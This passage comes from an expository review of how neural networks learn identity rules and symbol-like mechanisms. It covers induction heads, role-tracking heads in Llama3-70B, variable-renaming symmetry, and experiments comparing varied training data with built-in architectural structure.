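Renaming the variables only reorders the streams, and averages do not depend on order. Işık and Li proved that renaming the variables in the input therefore renames them in the output and changes nothing else. This is the second symmetry in Tupper and Shahriari's framework, which exchanges letters wherever they occur, and the model satisfies it exactly by design.

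The table compares results on formulas with up to ten variables. The first two models were trained on formulas with at most five. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model that newer models have since overtaken, was given four worked examples and tested on a smaller sample of the same problems.

| Model | Propositional logic | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings (Işık and colleagues) | 77.7% | 90.8% |
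| One stream per variable (Işık and Li) | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 81.5% |

The streams helped with propositional logic, where operators such as "either… or" make the relations between variables difficult. They made no difference in temporal logic, where Işık and Li think the main difficulty is reasoning about time. The two designs also used slightly different training data for the temporal problems.

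Another experiment shows how much an ordinary transformer can depend on names. Işık and Li renamed the variables in the training data so that they first appeared in the same order in every solution. This left the logic unchanged, but the ordinary transformer's accuracy on propositional problems with up to five variables fell from 95.6% to 41.6%. Accuracy was 93.3% with random embeddings and 98.0% with streams.

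They also measured consistency, which is 100% if renaming the variables changes only the names in a model's answer. Their own design scores 100% by construction. On propositional problems with five variables, GPT-5.2 scored 1%, although 99.7% of its answers in that experiment were correct. Many formulas have several solutions, and GPT-5.2 usually found a valid one, but seldom the same one after the variables were renamed. A low consistency score therefore does not always mean that new names lead to errors.

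Each variable adds a stream. With ten variables, the model took 5.13 milliseconds per problem, up from 3.38, but Işık and Li expect the computation to be prohibitive for programs with hundreds of variables. The model also cannot output a name that is absent from its input, because no stream exists for it. This limit does not matter when the task is to find values for given variables, but it rules out many tasks in programming and mathematics.

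In both designs, someone has to specify in advance which tokens are interchangeable. In natural language there may be no right answer. Işık and colleagues give the example of two variables in a program called *electricity bill* and *water bill*. Swapping the names throughout would not affect how the program runs, but the names carry information that a reader or a language model can use.

### New names made of familiar tokens

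Most language models rarely receive a token that was absent from their training, because they split an unfamiliar name into shorter tokens that did appear in training. The embeddings of these tokens have not collapsed, and the model has been trained to output each of them.

Lazić and colleagues made a preliminary study of this case with the 26 letters as tokens. They trained transformers on logic problems whose symbols were invented words, with a maximum length of two, three, four or five letters depending on the model, and tested them on new words. The models did well on words of the lengths they had trained on, but accuracy fell when the words were one letter longer than the maximum. Models trained on words of up to two or three letters tended to cut the longer words short. Those trained on words of up to four or five letters did this less often, but they confused words that began with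 the same letters, such as *abcde* and *abcdf*.

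## Varied training data against built-in structure, 2022–2026

Most large language models are ordinary transformers trained on enormous amounts of varied text, with none of the extra parts described so far. Their input rarely contains a token unseen in training, so applying an identity rule usually requires only combining familiar tokens in new ways. Many of these models do this well, so perhaps varied data can replace a built-in comparison or copying mechanism.

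### Copying that develops during training

The simplest learned form of copying comes from the *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how it works. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers then work together:

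1. A head in an earlier layer gives each position a record of the token before it. The position of "Dursley" now holds the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. The induction head, at the second "Mrs", looks for a position with "Mrs" in its record and so attends to "Dursley".
3. It raises the output score of "Dursley".

The procedure is the same for any tokens. The transformers that Jelassi and colleagues trained to copy long strings used a similar procedure, but looked up about five letters instead of one token.

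Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at predicting later mentions of "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Mrs Dursley" instead. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of this ability. For large models, the 2022 evidence was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later removed the induction heads from larger language models that were predicting artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Removing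 the same number of other heads made little difference.

No designer puts induction heads into a model, but the architecture determines whether they can form. One-layer transformers never developed them, because the lookup needs two steps. Olsson and colleagues then gave each head one extra trainable number, *s*, between 0 and 1, and changed the key by which other positions find position *j*:

new key of *j* = s × key of *j* + (1 − s) × key of *j* − 1.

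With this change, a head could find "Dursley" by looking for "Mrs" within a single layer. One-layer models learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) reports that the variety of distances in the training sequences also affects whether a transformer learns an induction head or a shortcut. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) finds that the time a simplified transformer takes to form an induction head grows with the square of the input's length.

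An induction head of this kind cannot apply the ABA pattern to new tokens. After *ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe*, it has no earlier *fe* to look up. The model has to match tokens by their roles in the pattern rather than by their identity.

### Heads that track roles

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such a mechanism in Llama3-70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern, made of random English tokens, and the first two items of a third. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

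They found three kinds of attention head, which act one after another:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, look back from the last item of a complete example to the item it repeats. They mainly pass on where that item stood in the example, not which token it was. The Abstractor does this by design.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, look from the end of the prompt to the last items of the complete examples and predict the next role, such as "same as the first".
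3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the item with that role in the incomplete example and copy it.

The main evidence comes from moving activity between two prompts. This is a shortened version, with one complete example instead of two:

| Prompt | Rule | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| *cat dog cat, sun map* | ABA | *sun* |
| *dog cat cat, map sun* | ABB | *sun* |

Both prompts have the answer *sun*, but for different reasons. Yang and colleagues copied the activity of one head at a time from the second prompt into the first. The answer should stay *sun* if the head carries the token, but change to *map*, which is wrong for both prompts, if it carries the role "same as the second". Heads in early and middle layers pushed the model towards *map* at the predicted positions. The researchers identified the retrieval heads using a second pair of prompts that shared the same rule but had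 the last two tokens swapped.

For each of the three kinds of head, switching off the heads with the strongest effects quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off the heads with the weakest effects in the same layers did this only when almost none were left on.

The symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads, since the scores for the two abilities were barely correlated (0.13). The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs still contained traces of the particular tokens. The causal tests used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, but they are still good evidence that this model represents roles separately from tokens.

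Yang and colleagues do not show where the mechanism came from, but they point out that transformers have two built-in features that could help it form. The dot product compares any two positions from the start of training, and each attention head uses one set of vectors to select positions and another to pass on information from them.

### Plain networks with graded codes

Ordinary feedforward networks have neither feature. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) nevertheless trained one with a single hidden layer of 100 units to recognise whether two objects were the same. They agree with Marcus that one-hot codes prevent this, so they represented each object by ten random graded numbers. The network did better than chance almost immediately and was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples.

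None of the test objects had occurred in training, but they were less unfamiliar to the network than Y in a one-hot code. Every object used the same ten input units, and each unit had already taken many values, so a new object was a new point in a region that the training data had covered. The network learned equality faster when it had first learned some properties of the objects, comparable to "is blue" or "has four sides".

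For ABA sequences, Geiger and colleagues trained an LSTM only on correct sequences. The network produced a vector and the program chose the symbol with the nearest code, so a new symbol could be the answer without having its own trained output unit, as in a pointer network. After training on all 380 sequences that 20 symbols allow, the network could continue sequences made of new symbols, but it needed tens of thousands of presentations. Each code had only two numbers, so 20 symbols probably covered the possible values fairly well.

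A harder task was to judge whether two pairs show the same relation. AA and BB do, and so do AB and CD, but AA and BC do not. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples. Geiger and colleagues then took a network that had learned simple equality and used it three times, once on each pair and once to compare the two results. The combined network was above chance with no further training and nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. Earlier learning helped, as they say, but they also placed the three copies by hand and gave them the same weights, so some of the gain may come from that structure.

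### Data or architecture?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tried to separate the influence of training data from that of built-in structure, and their findings favour data. Taylor Webb had previously favoured built-in structure, having helped design the Emergent Symbol Binding Network and the Abstractor.

They trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small from random weights. Each five-token prompt contained a complete ABA or ABB example followed by two new tokens. After *p q p r s* the answer is *r*, and after *p q q r s* it is *s*.

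The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama3-70B, but not the other two kinds. Instead, they stored the last two tokens in separate parts of their activity. Depending on the rule, later layers swapped the tokens or left them in place, so that the right one was in the part the output layer read.

To measure whether a network stored the rule separately from the tokens, Li and Webb averaged its activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts made of the same tokens. They then changed the activity on a new ABA prompt:

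new activity = old activity − ABA average + ABB average.

They did the reverse for ABB prompts. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the other rule's answer. A high flip rate means one fixed change reverses the rule whatever the tokens are.

They varied the training data in four ways:

| What varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
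| Number of different prompts | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | near 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens that only ever fill one role | near 0% when all do | 98% when none do |

A shortcut explains the last row. If *p* and *r* occur only in the A role, and *q* and *s* only in the B role, the network can identify the rule without comparing tokens, since an A token in third place always means ABA. Networks trained on such data with 100 tokens failed when Li and Webb swapped the two groups of tokens at test, but networks trained with large vocabularies passed. With thousands of tokens, learning each token's role is presumably harder than learning to compare them.

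Variety in the training data clearly matters, but some details of the experiments complicate that conclusion. Li and Webb usually measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy. With 50 or 100 tokens, the rate rose sharply if training continued much longer, so a larger vocabulary may determine how soon the mechanism appears rather than whether it appears. The comparison of 2 rules with 10 also changed the pattern length from three tokens to five.

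The third detail is that the flip rate differed between networks. On the same task with a vocabulary of 50, the usual 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it reached the accuracy threshold, while a much smaller two-layer transformer had 96.2%. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacks the capacity for the statistical shortcut. This is plausible, but it would mean that the outcome depends on the network as well as on the data.

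### What the altered networks still shared

To test the architecture, Li and Webb removed features of the transformer one at a time, and finally all attention. They trained all these networks with a vocabulary of 10,000.

| Network | What they changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Nothing | 100% |
| "No positional weight sharing" | Each position has its own weights in the feedforward layers | 100% |
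| Shared query, key and value | One matrix does the work of three | 100% |
| Learned attention scores | A small network replaces the dot product | about 90% |
| No attention | A plain network receives all positions side by side | 100% |

They conclude that the results identify "data diversity, not architecture, as the primary driver". The experiments support a narrower claim.

The variant without positional weight sharing still used the same weights at every position in its attention layers. Those layers compare tokens, so the variant kept the sharing that matters most for recognising sameness.

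Using one matrix for both queries and keys may help. It makes the attention scores symmetric, like the similarities in CoRelNet, which removes some flexibility but may add a bias towards matching.

The network without attention is the strongest case. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, but needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Its layers have separate weights for each position, but it looks up tokens at every position in one embedding table and uses the same table to score the output.

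A token therefore has the same 64 numbers in first and third place, apart from an added code for position. To copy it, the network must reproduce those numbers at the output. Training on any token adjusts the connections used for copying, so all 10,000 tokens share one set. In Marcus's copying task, by contrast, each digit had its own connections, which had to be trained separately. The embedding table is a form of weight sharing, and its graded vectors let tokens overlap in their features.

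With one exception, the tests also used symbols that had appeared in training. Li and Webb drew new combinations of tokens for each test prompt, but from the same vocabulary as the training prompts. With 24 prompts per step, the transformer had processed about 480,000 prompts after 20,000 steps, and each token had appeared in nearly 200 of them on average. The exception is the condition with only 200 training prompts, which can contain at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens. Most test tokens in that condition were unseen, and the networks failed. But 200 prompts may be too few for other reasons, so this failure does not show that new symbols were the cause.

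Li and Webb did show that a network without attention can learn the patterns ABA and ABB for familiar tokens if it has plenty of varied data. This was not obvious, because Weyde and Kopparti's plain networks had stayed at chance on new combinations of 12 familiar letters.

The results were much the same in a second task, where the network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". The intervention changes which of the two pairs the network links to the last name. The flip rate rose from 23% with a vocabulary of 5 to nearly 100% with larger ones, and was 100% for both a transformer and a network without attention. It fell to 44% when every token occurred only as a name or only as an attribute.

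### Why the proofs still hold

The proofs that fully connected networks must fail on unseen symbols assume that each position has its own one-hot input units, so these successes need not contradict them. An earlier paper by Tong and Pehlevan, *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024), shows how much the failure depends on this assumption.

A single embedding table encoded two one-hot symbols, and a plain network with four hidden layers classified them as the same or different. The networks were trained on half of the symbols and tested on the other half. They did substantially better than chance with more than about 512 symbols in total, and were almost perfect with more than about 4,096.

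The proof of failure swaps Y and Z in the second position only. With a shared table, the swap affects both positions and turns YY into ZZ, so the proof no longer rules out success.

| Result for plain networks | How symbols enter | Test symbols | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues | Separate one-hot units for each position | Unseen | Must fail |
| Geiger and colleagues | Random graded vectors | Unseen | Nearly perfect after somewhat over 1,000 examples |
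| *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* | One embedding table for all positions | Unseen | Nearly perfect beyond about 4,096 symbols |
| Li and Webb | One embedding table, also used for the output | Familiar, in new combinations | Flip rate of 100% |

Tong and Pehlevan call the input scheme in the proof "pathological" because most practitioners use an embedding table. This is a fair objection to the theorem's relevance to modern networks, but the table is also built-in structure, because it gives a symbol the same vector in every position before any training.

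Tong and Pehlevan also describe conditions under which varied data are enough. A network will give nearly right answers on new inputs if it fits its training data, if the right answer and the network's output both change gradually with the input, and if every new input is close enough to a training input. Training on more symbols makes a close match more likely. They present this only as a very coarse upper bound on the variety needed, but it is similar in spirit to McClelland and Plaut's 1999 argument that new items benefit from earlier learning by resembling old ones.

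Classifying symbols as "same" or "different" is also easier than producing a new symbol. Lazić and colleagues found that transformers learned never to output unused tokens, and that the embeddings of those tokens became nearly identical. Li and Webb's networks also use one embedding table for input and output, but without weight decay. Nobody has tested whether they could complete *p q p r s* if *r* were a token they had never seen.

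How a network trains also matters, alongside its data and architecture. In their 2025 study, Tong and Pehlevan also tested the effect of richness, meaning how much a network's hidden weights change during training, on a version of Kim and colleagues' pixel-pattern task that placed the patterns on a fixed grid. Networks whose weights changed a lot did equally well in larger images, while those whose weights barely changed got worse as the images grew.

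### When matching and copying is not enough

Learned copying can also fit the training data without producing the generalisation a researcher wants. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied transitive inference, which is concluding that A > C from A > B and B > C. This inference depends on a relation of order rather than sameness.

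One experiment used seven images in a ranked order. Each prompt listed all pairs of neighbours in the ranking, labelled to show which image was higher, and then asked about one of these pairs. The images and their order changed with every prompt, so a small transformer could not memorise the ranking. It learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label, and induction heads formed as its error suddenly dropped.

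The transformer did well on pairs of neighbouring items but showed no transitive inference. It was above chance on more distant pairs only if they included the highest or lowest item. Those pairs are easy to judge without inference because the highest item, for example, is never the lower one in a pair.

The training data in this experiment contained many different symbols, in a new order each time, but the questions lacked variety. When Geerts and colleagues added questions about more distant pairs, the transformer did learn transitive inference.

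A different kind of earlier training also worked. The researchers first trained a transformer on prompts containing pairs of *x* and *f(x) = Wx*, where the weights *W* changed from prompt to prompt. The transformer then showed transitive inference on the ranking task, without an induction circuit. They think the linear task encourages a network to give each item a number, and the ordering of numbers is transitive.

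In another experiment, the order stayed fixed throughout training, so the network could store it in its weights. This network made transitive inferences after training only on pairs of neighbouring items.

Geerts and colleagues do not treat the match-and-copy solution as a mistake. The neighbouring pairs do not determine the other answers, and some relations, such as "beats" in rock-paper-scissors, are not transitive. But the result shows that "more diverse data" is incomplete advice, because whoever chooses the data has to know which kind of variety will make the shortcut fail, just as the designer of a convolutional network has to know which changes to the input should not matter.

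Language models showed a related effect. Six of the seven models tested did better when told to imagine the items on a number line than when told to imagine them on a circle. The difference was largest when the order in the prompt did not match the real-world order, for instance when the prompt described a goldfish as larger than a dolphin.

### Symbols in the problem and symbols in the mechanism

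Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) conclude more broadly from such work, in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, that the traditional evidence no longer shows that the mind works by manipulating symbols. Psychologists have long pointed to people's ability to combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn rules from few examples, but modern neural networks now do similar things.

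The argument uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the *computational* level, which describes what problem a system solves, and the *algorithmic* level, which describes how the system solves it. Griffiths and colleagues think symbolic systems such as grammar and logic still describe the problem well, but that neural networks may describe the mechanism better. They allow that a network may implement a symbolic system. The role-tracking heads in Llama3-70B could be an example.

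They give much of the credit to meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems and so acquires a more useful inductive bias. On this view, earlier training can supply the inductive bias that Marcus found missing. His own attempts to supply it this way failed, but they used far less data, with much less variety.

Griffiths and colleagues also concede that language models train on trillions of words, whereas people hear or read an estimated 10 to 100 million while learning a language, and that models restricted to that amount are much less impressive. They acknowledge that the training data include computer code and other products of symbolic systems. They also grant that transformers already have something like memory addressing, which is central to symbolic computing, because the content at one position can direct attention to another.

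These concessions support the best reply from advocates of built-in structure, which is that it reduces the amount of data a network needs. Varied data may produce the right mechanism eventually, but people do not need half a million examples to learn ABA. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network needed only four training problems to learn sameness. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* argues for plain networks, but it also predicts that architectures with stronger inductive biases will do better when data are scarce. Li and Webb's comparisons of architectures all used training sets with millions of prompts, so they do not show which network would do better with little data.

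Built-in structure can also guarantee behaviour that training only makes likely. In Işık and Li's model with one stream per variable, renaming the variables can change only the names in the answer, however little data the model was trained on.

The risk of built-in structure is that it may not suit the task. Tong and Pehlevan (2024) tested a network with a relational bottleneck, which received only the dot products between points. It learned to find the point nearest to a given one, or the point outside a cluster, more efficiently than a plain network or a transformer. But it failed to find the point that lay off a line, which the plain network could do. Adding two layers after the bottleneck solved the problem with little extra computation. The dot products therefore contained enough information, but the original network was too simple to use it.
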